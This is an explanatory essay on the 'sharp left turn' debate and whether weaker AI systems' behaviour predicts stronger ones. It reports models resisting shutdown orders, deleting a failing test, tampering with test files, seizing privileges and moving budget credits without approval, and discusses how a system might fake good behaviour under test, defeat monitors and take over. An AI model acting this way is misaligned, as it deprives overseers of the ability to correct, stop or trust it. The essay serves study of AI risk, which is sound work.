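# The sharp left turn and whether the behaviour of weaker AI systems can predict that of stronger ones

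## The dispute over evidence from weaker AI systems

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how advanced AI might go wrong. Nate Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk, set it out in a 2022 essay. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside the situations its developers trained it in, but its good behaviour will not carry over. If he is right, the behaviour of today's systems is poor evidence about the behaviour of far more capable ones. Critics answer that AI systems change gradually, so weaker systems do provide evidence about stronger ones. Researchers can only test systems that already exist, so the dispute affects how much those tests should reassure anyone about future systems.

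Some of those tests now measure how often AI models seek power, and the rates are usually low. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven leading models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for actions that the work did not require, such as a model giving itself unrestricted control of the machine. After the researchers corrected an automated judge against human verdicts, the rate of power-seeking across 2,800 tasks ranged from zero to 5.6 percent, depending on the model. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office-like jobs with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

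These totals depend on what counts as seeking power. Azarm and colleagues include resistance to termination in their definition, but they separately scored cases where a model refused to abandon its task despite an order with the correct code. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 percent of those orders, reasoning that they looked like an outsider's trick. On the other hand, the highest rate of power seeking, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, includes cases where the model seems to have been confused about its assignment.

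Even if the low rates are roughly right, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that they do not count against the prediction that far more capable systems will seek power. Their review of 19 studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, rates loss of control "weakly plausible", but they add that this rating "does not constrain plausibility at higher capability levels". One reason is that the studies have weaknesses, and a weak study rules out little. The other is that the feared behaviour may emerge only in systems more capable than any yet tested, a worry that better studies of today's systems would not remove.

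### The terms of the dispute

A system's *capability* is what it can do if it tries, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate the difference. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told it to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite orders to stop, their judge flagged power-seeking in all 40 runs. Without such instructions, the corrected rate was 5.6 percent of tasks.

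A low rate of misbehaviour can reflect a lack of ability as easily as a lack of inclination. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate in *SysAdmin*, but it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, and none of its 1,576 commands touched the test files that other models tampered with. There is little reason to expect a more capable model to leave those files alone too. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, called this general difficulty the lab mice problem, because researchers who want to study deception in AI but have only systems too weak to deceive are like doctors who can experiment only on mice. He expected the problem to be temporary, and it has since eased. Deception has the broadest evidence of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assess, although they doubt whether models that deceive in artificial set-ups are pursuing goals of their own.

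*Alignment* is the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. A coding assistant is aligned in that respect if it repairs a faulty program, but not if it deletes the test the program keeps failing. GPT-5.2 deleted the test in one *SysAdmin* run after struggling for 15 turns to configure a server. Misalignment need not be dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that a system that valued human consumption of green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned.

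*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Survival is the standard example, because a system that no longer exists can pursue no goal at all, whether the goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together under this name:

- power would help with a wide range of goals;
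- a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power;
- they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

He observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The disputed prediction concerns humanity's permanent disempowerment, and the benchmarks test nothing on that scale. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, a model called GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's budget without approval. This is far less extreme than seeking to run the world, and a model that leaves the credits alone might still take a larger prize.

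*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Thorstad describes a game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. His objection that many such examples come from very simple systems is fair, but language models have the problem too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for policymakers, notes that a prompt in a language uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past a model's safeguards. The most important shift here is from a world in which AI systems cannot overpower people to one in which they can. Karnofsky calls it arguably the most inconvenient distribution shift possible.

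### Three meanings of "threshold"

Anyone who discounts today's evidence assumes a *threshold*, a level of capability at which evidence from weaker systems stops applying. A *sub-threshold system* is one below that level, and every system researchers have observed so far is sub-threshold. Writers place the threshold at different levels.

Soares means reasoning that works far outside training, the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Humans used it to reach the moon, although evolution never selected them for building rockets. An AI system with enough of it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats.

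Others mean the ability to take over. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who published a series of essays on the alignment problem in 2025, uses Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead large enough for complete world domination. This threshold also depends on the system's surroundings, since better computer security raises it and giving AI systems control of important institutions lowers it.

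A third meaning is general superiority to humans, or superintelligence. Karnofsky compares preparing for it to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might use concepts that people could not learn in centuries, and might manipulate their own internal workings to mislead anyone inspecting them.

Reaching one of the three levels does not guarantee reaching the others. Healthy adults all reason in the general way that Soares describes, but none of them can take over the world alone. Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities might manage it together, because companies would run huge numbers of copies throughout the economy. Takeover would then become possible before any system was superior to people. Conversely, a system that surpassed people at everything might still be unable to gain power if its surroundings were secure enough. Soares tends to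 merge the levels because he expects the first system with sufficiently general reasoning to threaten the whole world more or less alone. A reader who doubts that can accept much of what he writes about reasoning and still think that humanity will have time to study such systems before they become dangerous.

### Why good behaviour might not carry over

One reason to discount the evidence is Soares's claim that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He argues that very different kinds of training all teach a system to think accurately and usefully, but nothing comparable directs its goals towards those its developers wanted. If he is right, the system itself changes as it crosses the threshold, and good behaviour that was genuine beforehand stops.

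Another reason to doubt evidence from weaker systems is that the available options change, even if the system does not. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how content she is with her job, how likely she is to succeed, and how much she fears being caught. If her chances improved, she could decide differently even though her character was the same. Years of honest work while theft was hopeless would be weak evidence of what she would do once it became easy.

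Today's models already behave differently, on a small scale, when their options change. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route to finishing a task, leaving only a forbidden shortcut, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference. The researchers warn that the size of the effect is specific to their tasks, and a shortcut in an office system is a poor stand-in for a chance to seize power. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a rate measured under one set of options as a fixed trait of the model.

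A system might also hide its aims by behaving well when it recognises a test, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Concealment has a large literature, but a change in capability or options would undercut the evidence even from a system that wasn't hiding anything.

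### A simple model of carry-over

A little arithmetic shows what these arguments do to the evidence. It is an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk.

Let *t* be the *carry-over probability*, the probability that behaviour above the threshold matches behaviour below it. If the behaviour does not carry over, observations of weaker systems are irrelevant, and the stronger system is dangerous with a prior probability *p*, based on theory alone. Suppose researchers see benign behaviour below the threshold. The stronger system is then dangerous only if that behaviour does not persist, which has probability 1 − *t*, so the overall probability of danger is (1 − *t*)*p*.

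If researchers see bad behaviour instead, carry-over means that the stronger system also behaves badly, so the probability becomes *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*. With *p* = 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Carry-over probability *t* | Danger after benign behaviour | Danger after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

The gap between the two results equals *t* in every row. A low *t* therefore weakens both alarming and reassuring evidence, and at *t* = 0 a model that blackmails its operators in a test is no more informative than one that obeys them.

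Carlsmith makes a similar complaint in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an essay about Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He writes that people worried about alignment often "try to have the evidence both ways". They count bad behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour there as a sign that it is easy. He allows that someone may claim to learn nothing from either kind of behaviour and cite the bad cases only as illustrations.

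Yudkowsky and Soares are open to the charge. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that nobody knows how much current AI systems will overlap with smarter-than-human ones. In the model's terms, *t* is unknown. The same page presents blackmail by an early version of Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other episodes as what one would expect if AI systems have strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness.

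They do have a reason for treating good and bad cases differently. A system that deeply wants to help and a system with odd drives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so telling them apart requires looking at strange and high-pressure situations. This justifies giving a pleasant conversation less weight than a blackmail attempt, but it doesn't justify ignoring good conduct under pressure. In *Instrumental Choices*, GLM-5.1 made its budget transfer after the official route had failed, while GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked route, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. If GLM-5.1's conduct raises the probability of danger from later systems, GPT-5.5's has to lower it by some amount. One could assign bad behaviour a higher *t* than good behaviour, perhaps because power stays useful whatever else changes, but that claim needs its own argument.

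Disagreement about *t* also affects how people interpret models' answers to moral questions. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. Thorstad uses the exchange to illustrate why capable systems may be much less likely to cause disaster by following a badly stated goal. Soares had written in 2022 that he would not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He argued that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think an enhanced chimpanzee would be more willing to give up its hunger drive. Thorstad's use of such answers presupposes a *t* well above zero, while Soares's position amounts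 to a *t* close to zero, though neither disputes that models can give them.

In the model, behaviour is either benign or bad, but the benchmarks report rates. High carry-over from weaker to stronger systems is reassuring only if the rate of bad behaviour is very low. If a stronger system kept a 1 percent rate and had 100 independent chances to seize power, the probability of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

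Given benign behaviour so far, the two camps disagree more because of *t* than because of *p*. If one person starts with *p* = 0.6 and another with *p* = 0.9, but both accept *t* = 0.9, they end at 0.06 and 0.09, so they largely agree. If both start with *p* = 0.6, but one puts *t* at 0 and the other at 0.9, they end at 0.6 and 0.06, a factor of ten apart. The dispute is thus largely about the value of *t* and whether anyone can learn it in advance. Observing it directly would require a system above the threshold, and by then it might be too late to use the answer. Any earlier estimate has to rest on smaller transitions, such as the step from one model to its successor, and on some argument that the larger transition will resemble them.

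## The sharp left turn: why capabilities might outrun alignment

Soares and Yudkowsky expect the step to dangerous AI to be unlike the step from one of today's models to its successor, because they think training fixes a system's competence much more firmly than its goals. If the two steps were alike, tests of current systems would be fairly good evidence about what comes next. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, makes this argument in a few dense paragraphs. Soares's essay from the same summer gave it the name "sharp left turn" and a worked example.

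Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks alignment is impossible. Soares describes it as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field". Yudkowsky guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Both also set a low standard for success. They would accept a system with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

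### One destination for competence, many for goals

The argument starts from the observation that very different tasks require the same reasoning skills. Planning delivery routes and debugging programs, for example, both involve keeping track of what is true and working out what each action will lead to. A system that learns these skills on one task can also use them on others. Yudkowsky's example is that any method for driving red cars will also work for blue ones. Soares compares the skills to arithmetic. Someone who learns to add up four people's bags of apples and divide the total between two people has learned rules that apply to many other things.

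Training also corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to the network to reduce its errors. If a system has a false belief about how the world works, some of its predictions fail, and the adjustments make the belief more accurate. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". Training corrects a goal only if the goal leads to bad conduct in the training cases. A goal that fits all of those cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere produces no error to correct. The game-playing agent that hoarded keys had this problem. While keys were scarce, wanting keys and wanting to open chests led to much the same moves, so training did little to favour one goal over the other.

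Soares combines these points by comparing general competence to an "attractor well", a basin into which a ball rolls from many starting points. Training on almost any set of hard tasks pushes a system towards general competence. But competence can serve many goals, so the system's goal is a "free parameter" that this push doesn't determine. The difficulty of setting the goal doesn't depend on human values being complicated. In a follow-up essay, Soares says that nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, although diamond is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice.

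One reply is that whenever developers penalise a harmful action, training should make the system a little better behaved as well as a little more capable. Soares objects to a version of this reply because it assumes "all of the system's cognitive gains come from the training". He expects many gains to come from elsewhere, much as modern people owe a large part of their abilities to culture and textbooks. A system that improved by studying and reflecting could become far more capable without any developer correcting its goals along the way.

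In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky describes a more concrete version of the argument that he worked through with Soares. They imagined developers training a very large language model to imitate a human researcher called Alice. The model has to pick up general habits, such as stepping back to look at the whole problem and removing obstacles, to predict what Alice does when her research plan runs out. But it can learn to predict that she won't murder strangers for their money while learning almost nothing about kindness, because such murders would be a bad strategy for nearly any goal she might have. Later the model goes beyond anything Alice did. Faults in its problem-solving make it fail at things, so it can notice and repair them, but Soares sees no reason to expect a similar repair of faults in its restraint. He was about 85 percent confident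 that training of this general kind would produce a dangerous system. Karnofsky thought that possible but much less likely, at least for some ways of training.

Even if competence favours no particular goal, it works against *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Given instrumental convergence, a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals will also find reasons to avoid shutdown. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a consistent formal description of an agent that accepts shutdown but does not try to bring it about, and never found one.

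Yudkowsky likens training a capable system to be corrigible to teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 while leaving the rest of its arithmetic intact. Enough drilling might produce that answer on familiar problems, but a system that solves new problems from general rules will keep getting 444. The better it gets at arithmetic, the more the exception looks to it like a mistake.

Specialists have disagreed about these steps from the start. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave short verdicts on each item in Yudkowsky's list. One of the points they agreed on most was that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. They were divided on whether capabilities generalize further than alignment and whether alignment lacks a simple core. One suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple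 core, and another thought there might be a system with alignment as an attractor. These opinions are too brief to be full rebuttals, but the argument is weakest where the researchers were divided, because it is easier to show that competence has an attractor than to show that good goals have none.

### OpenMind's successful tests

Soares illustrates the argument with an invented company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The staff teach the systems to let characters designated as operators remove the systems from a game, as practice for shutdown. They also train a system not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. The systems learn to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, as easily as other questions.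 The staff conclude that alignment is easy and that they don't know what MIRI was worried about.

Then one system begins to reason well far outside its training. Soares expects some of OpenMind's training to persist. The staff had trained the system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and better reasoning reinforces that lesson because wishful thinking is a reasoning error. But better reasoning does not reinforce its acceptance of shutdown. The system can now see that shutdown would interfere with whatever it is pursuing, so it starts to avoid being shut down and deceives the staff where that is useful.

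OpenMind's measurements were accurate, but its staff concluded too much from them. A system might leave a game because it cares what the operators want, because it was trained to leave by reflex, or because it is too limited to see any advantage in staying, and its behaviour would look the same in all three cases. Soares therefore expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and to "build a false sense of security". If he is right, the rising scores partly reflect the systems' growing ability to learn whatever developers reward.

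The story explains the argument but isn't evidence for it, since Soares wrote the ending. OpenMind's tests are also weaker than some that researchers now run, because nothing in the story suggests that OpenMind's systems understood what they could gain by staying in a game. By contrast, GPT-5.5 had a usable shortcut when it kept to the rules in *Instrumental Choices*, so its restraint is some evidence of what it does when misconduct would help it, at least in small matters.

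Soares's argument doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself to be more intelligent and uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He accepts that this could happen, and readers often take it to be what the sharp left turn means. But humans are far more capable than other animals, even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them. (Whether human evolution is a good guide to AI is a separate dispute.) The argument also doesn't require a system to become a near-perfect reasoner. Humans are far from that, and a system about as general as humans would be enough to worry him.

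### Which claim discounts the evidence?

In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, also at DeepMind, split the argument into claims that one can accept or reject individually.

- Claim 1: an AI system's capabilities generalize to many domains for which nobody specifically trained it.
- Claim 1a, optional: its capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time.
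- Claim 1b, optional: they generalize in a sudden transition rather than gradually.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

They also proposed mechanisms for each kind of gain. Most of those for Claim 1 involve learning outside the training process. A system might reason about how to think better, hand parts of a problem to subagents, or write documents for its own later use, accumulating knowledge much as human cultures do. Training might also produce a general meta-learning algorithm, a method for learning how to learn, which could replace a collection of separate tricks and greatly speed up later learning.

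Longer effective reasoning could have a similar result. Developers might give a system memory, or try to restrict its memory and fail because its outputs affected the world and came back to it as inputs. The system might also learn a faster way of thinking from a piece of text, so that it could do a week's thinking with the computing power once needed for a day's. Developers have since lengthened models' reasoning on purpose, in systems such as OpenAI's o1, so this mechanism is less speculative than it was in 2022.

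For claim 1b to hold, something must turn steady progress into a jump. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a system might improve gradually at many skills whose usefulness depends on one it still lacks. That skill could be situational awareness, an understanding of what the system is and how its training and deployment work. Once the system had it, it could plan using knowledge that had previously been of little use. A well-chosen prompt might also bring out abilities already present in the network. Alignment methods that adjust the network during training would then come too late.

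Only Claim 2 gives a reason to doubt that good behaviour below the threshold is good evidence about behaviour above it. Under Claim 1, a system will be able to do more, and under Claim 3, people won't be able to stop or repair it if something goes wrong. Both could be true of a system that kept behaving as well as it did before.

A sudden jump in capability doesn't by itself establish Claim 2. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Its objective stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had watched its clumsy early games and predicted that the later version would also try to win would have been right. Go is an easy case, because the rules define winning exactly and the training rewarded nothing else, but it shows that capability can grow very fast without the objective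 changing.

Claim 2 could also hold without a jump. If acceptance of shutdown gradually declined over five years as successive systems became more competent, tests from the first year would be poor evidence about systems in the fifth. But developers could see the decline happening, so suddenness matters mainly to Claim 3. Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways Claim 3 could hold. People might miss the transition because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they might notice it but be unable to make progress on alignment in time.

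Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of the argument, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) he bets that the change will happen more gradually than in a single training run. He thinks the transition may last a couple of years, and he expects people to squander that time.

Soares supports Claim 2 partly by imagining what would happen to a monitoring tool. A proposal called eliciting latent knowledge would train one AI system to report what another knows, including any plan to deceive. Soares expects two failures. If the monitored system's new abilities came from outside gradient descent, developers might be unable to correct its bad behaviour through further training, at least quickly. Its concepts might also become unreadable. He compares the developers to scientists who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and come to understand the visual cortex well, but then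 face animals that invent a language and start doing abstract mathematics.

This reasoning is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Claim 2 covers the failure of monitoring tools as well as the failure of trained dispositions, and only the failure of dispositions directly lowers the carry-over probability *t*. A monitoring tool can fail while the system it monitors continues to behave well. The developers would lose a source of assurance and would be right to worry, but the system's earlier conduct would still be some evidence of how it will behave.

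Byrnes links growing competence to failing dispositions more directly. He describes open-ended discovery as a loop of generating ideas, selecting those that hold up, and building on them. Human science works this way, and an AI system that could run the whole loop unaided would keep discovering options that didn't exist during its training. Byrnes calls this a "self-generated distribution shift". The system keeps getting evidence about whether its ideas are true, but no comparable feedback shows whether its motives still lead to what its developers wanted.

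In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models didn't run this loop to any significant degree, and he concluded that observing them couldn't settle the matter. Anyone who relies on that judgement now has to check whether it holds for the models of late 2026.

### Would a system lose its trained goals?

Even if Soares is right that nothing pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended, good goals wouldn't necessarily drift away. A ball on a level table stays where someone puts it. Similarly, if training had given a system the intended goal, the system might keep that goal as it became more competent.

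In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022), Thane Ruthenis argues that a capable system would protect its goals, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Soares uses the same kind of reasoning to predict that systems will resist shutdown, so anyone who accepts that reasoning should take Ruthenis's argument seriously too. Ruthenis concludes that a sufficiently safe goal, once in place before the turn, "should persist forever". He even thinks the turn would help, because the system could then defend the goal against further training.

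Ruthenis doesn't think this makes alignment easy. A system whose picture of the world changed would have to work out what its old goal meant in the new picture, and it could get this wrong. Similarly, someone who wants to keep the family farm going would have to decide whether turning it into a solar park counts, if that were the only way it could survive. Ruthenis also doubts that ordinary training instils the right goal in the first place, because it shapes behaviour in the training situations and may not change the goal behind that behaviour.

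Krakovna and her co-authors turned a similar idea into a plan in a sequel to their list of claims, published in the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). Developers would search for a model with good goals before the turn and rely on the model to preserve them. The order matters because a model that understood its own training while it still had bad goals might learn to hide them. Developers would therefore restart the search at early signs of deception. A model that already had good goals would try to keep them through the transition, and it might refuse a new way of thinking that it expected to corrupt them. The plan could still work if some monitoring tools failed during the transition.

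The plan may still fail. Deceptive models might be much more common than well-intentioned ones, and current tools might not tell them apart. Models might also become able to reflect on their goals only when they become generally competent, which would be too late to help. The researchers think this ability will probably come earlier. For example, people who are poor planners in general can still foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers.

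Soares's conclusion therefore needs more than a free parameter. The best candidate for the missing premise is that the system never had the intended goal. This fits his description of alignment properties as "revealed to be shallow". The key-hoarding agent kept the same goal when keys became plentiful, and the new situation showed that this goal was mistaken. On this reading, a system's tendency to protect its goals is part of the danger, because it would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one.

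Much then depends on how well the tests detect mistaken goals, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance, before any testing, that training has produced the intended goal, and that a system with that goal always passes. If a system with a mistaken goal would also always pass, a pass leaves the chance at 20 percent. If it would pass half the time, a pass raises the chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent. If it would pass one time in ten, the chance rises to 71 percent. Suppose also that an intended goal has a 90 percent chance of surviving the turn. The chance that a system that passed has the intended goal and keeps it through the turn is then 18, 30 or 64 percent.

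In all three cases the goal is equally stable, so the differences come entirely from the tests. Soares's claim that there is no attractor for goals is a reason to start with a low figure such as 20 percent, but it doesn't imply that every test is uninformative. OpenMind's moral questions are close to the first case, because any system that knows what its examiners want to hear can answer them. A tempting opportunity to break a rule is more informative, provided the system doesn't behave well because it recognises the test.

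Training might also replace a good goal with a different one. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay, describes a network that begins as a loose collection of rules of thumb which together serve some goal fairly well. Gradient descent moves the network towards a more coherent agent because such an agent would score higher, but the new agent can have different goals as long as it does well on the training tasks. If the goals changed during this transition, earlier observations would describe a system that no longer existed. The reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well and offers no experiment, but researchers could look for this process in the training of weaker networks.

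Reflection could also change a system's goals after training. In the exchange with Karnofsky, Soares argues that difficult research requires a system to keep asking what it is really trying to do and why. People who ask themselves this sometimes discover that they care about only part of what they thought they did, and an AI system might do the same, with results nobody chose. Byrnes is unsure whether original research must lead to such self-examination. He regards self-examination as neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know more about the training method before taking a stronger view. His caution seems right, because reflection might just as easily lead a system to reject a crude rule in favour of the intention behind it.

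The case against trained deference is stronger than the case against trained goals. If Yudkowsky is right about corrigibility, a habit of accepting shutdown will tend to erode as a system becomes more competent. A test in which a weak system lets itself be switched off therefore deserves a lower *t* than a test of what the system is trying to achieve. The pressure against deference still depends on the system's goal, since a system that wanted above all to respect its operators' decisions would have less reason to resist them. Soares grants that deference of this kind may be much easier to achieve than a full grasp of human values, because it doesn't take much ethical subtlety to see that killing everyone is bad. But he objects that nobody has explained how to make a system aim at deference and keep aiming at it.

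Carlsmith doubts that the free parameter is likely to start with an alien value, because developers first train today's models on a vast amount of human writing, which may give them many human-like traits. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) makes the stronger claim stated in its title. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. But he considers the existing arguments suggestive, and strong enough to justify a significant effort to prevent that outcome.

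## The before-and-after argument, which needs no sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that does not depend on a sharp left turn. In their 2025 book they present it as the central difficulty of aligning superintelligence. Developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment has to hold after it gains that power. Nobody can safely test whether it will, because a failed test would leave no one to learn from it. The argument applies whether systems gain the ability to take over in an afternoon or over twenty years.

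Several reviewers nevertheless took the book to depend on a sudden leap. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum question, collects their remarks ("FOOM" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement). Clara Collier, for example, thought the claim that humanity gets only one shot assumed that today's systems are too unlike later ones for present work to matter. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reading in the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects continuous progress to give developers more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied that people can observe failures and learn from them on one side of the gap, but a failure on the other side kills the observer. Moving smoothly between the two sides "does not change the need to generalize across them".

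Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that earlier experiments and failures teach them nothing. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. The need to succeed on the first critical try is compatible with any value of the carry-over probability *t*, whereas *t* would be zero if earlier experiments taught developers nothing.

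### Bob, fake weapons and Newton

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country, and who first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and deny him the job. He never gets the chance to send the army to intimidate parliament. Bob would pass this trial if he were decent, but also if he were patient enough to wait for real power before abusing it.

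Developers could try to make the trial more realistic by persuading a weak AI that it could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and training it not to take the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI which falls for this is less intelligent than the one they are worried about. It has also only been told that it has a weapon, whereas a more capable system might build one itself and understand it in detail. Training that worked on gullible systems with fake options would then have to work on shrewd systems with real ones.

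How much this matters depends on why the weak system held back. If it thought that overthrowing its developers would be wrong, getting better at spotting fake opportunities gives it no reason to change its mind. If it had only learned to avoid situations that resemble the training scenarios, it might not avoid a real opportunity that looks different. Even so, a test that fools the system shows what it does when it believes it could seize power, which Bob's trial does not show.

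Looking inside the system might help to distinguish these cases. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that researchers with a good theory of cognition could predict the mental state an AI would enter on seeing a real opportunity, and then produce a similar state in the laboratory. But the theory would still be untested on an AI that had a real opportunity. The AI's mind might change as it grew more capable, and any successors it built might work differently again. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such problems are always hopeless, because engineers have sometimes succeeded on the first try in conditions they couldn't reproduce, as with space probes. But those engineers had robust tools and strong theories, which the two writers think AI researchers lack.

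A strong theory can also fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. In another of the supplement's examples, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which predicts events accurately in a thousand domains, and they ask permission to launch. The mission would fail because Newton's laws are inaccurate near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of those anomalies.

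In this example, the error in Newton's laws grows gradually with speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a spacecraft's kinetic energy is about 0.8 percent higher than Newton's formula predicts. At half the speed of light it is 24 percent higher, and at nine tenths it is more than three times the predicted figure. Scientists who could fly a probe at a tenth of the speed of light, and then another at half, would therefore find the error before making the delivery. The aliens' bargain is dangerous because it rules out those flights. Gradual testing might not expose a misaligned AI in the same way, because the AI could have a motive to behave well until nobody can stop it.

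### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky had made much the same case in *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He compares testing a weak AI to drawing samples from a barrel. Samples from barrel A can support a statistical guarantee about later samples from barrel A, but not about samples from barrel B, though they may still be informative if the barrels are similar. One could say that the mass of an electron before and after 1 January 2017 comes from two barrels, but nobody would expect the two masses to differ. A general doubt about induction is therefore not enough, and Yudkowsky doesn't rely on one. Anyone who distrusts tests of weak AI needs a specific reason to expect stronger AI to behave differently.

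He explains his reasons with a deliberately oversimplified story about an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it gets control of some simple robots and finds that tickling also works, so the programmers block that method. It then reads Wikipedia and learns about heroin. By now it understands its programmers well enough to know that they would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves reassuringly and waits. Eventually it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that meet its definition of happiness as efficiently as possible.

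In this argument, the AI's way of choosing actions stays the same while its options grow. Arbital uses *U* for what the AI maximises and *V* for what people value, with *V* set to zero if nobody runs the AI. The AI always picks the policy with the highest expected *U* from those it can find and carry out. That policy may have a positive *V* when the AI has few options and a negative *V* when it has more. Suppose *U* counts smiles, and answering questions well produces 10 smiles and has a *V* of +5, while handing out heroin produces 1,000 smiles and has a *V* of −500. An AI that can only answer questions will look aligned, but the same AI will hand out heroin once it can get some.

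Choosing the policy with the highest *U* also tends to select one for which *U* overstates *V*, and this gets worse as the set of policies grows. Yudkowsky calls this Goodhart's Curse.

Up to this point the AI has no need to deceive anyone. Once it understands that its programmers would object, it can take what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, behaving as they wish until they can no longer stop it. In the formal version, the programmers expect *V* to be positive in the long run under a given policy, but the AI expects *V* to be positive under that policy only while it still needs their approval.

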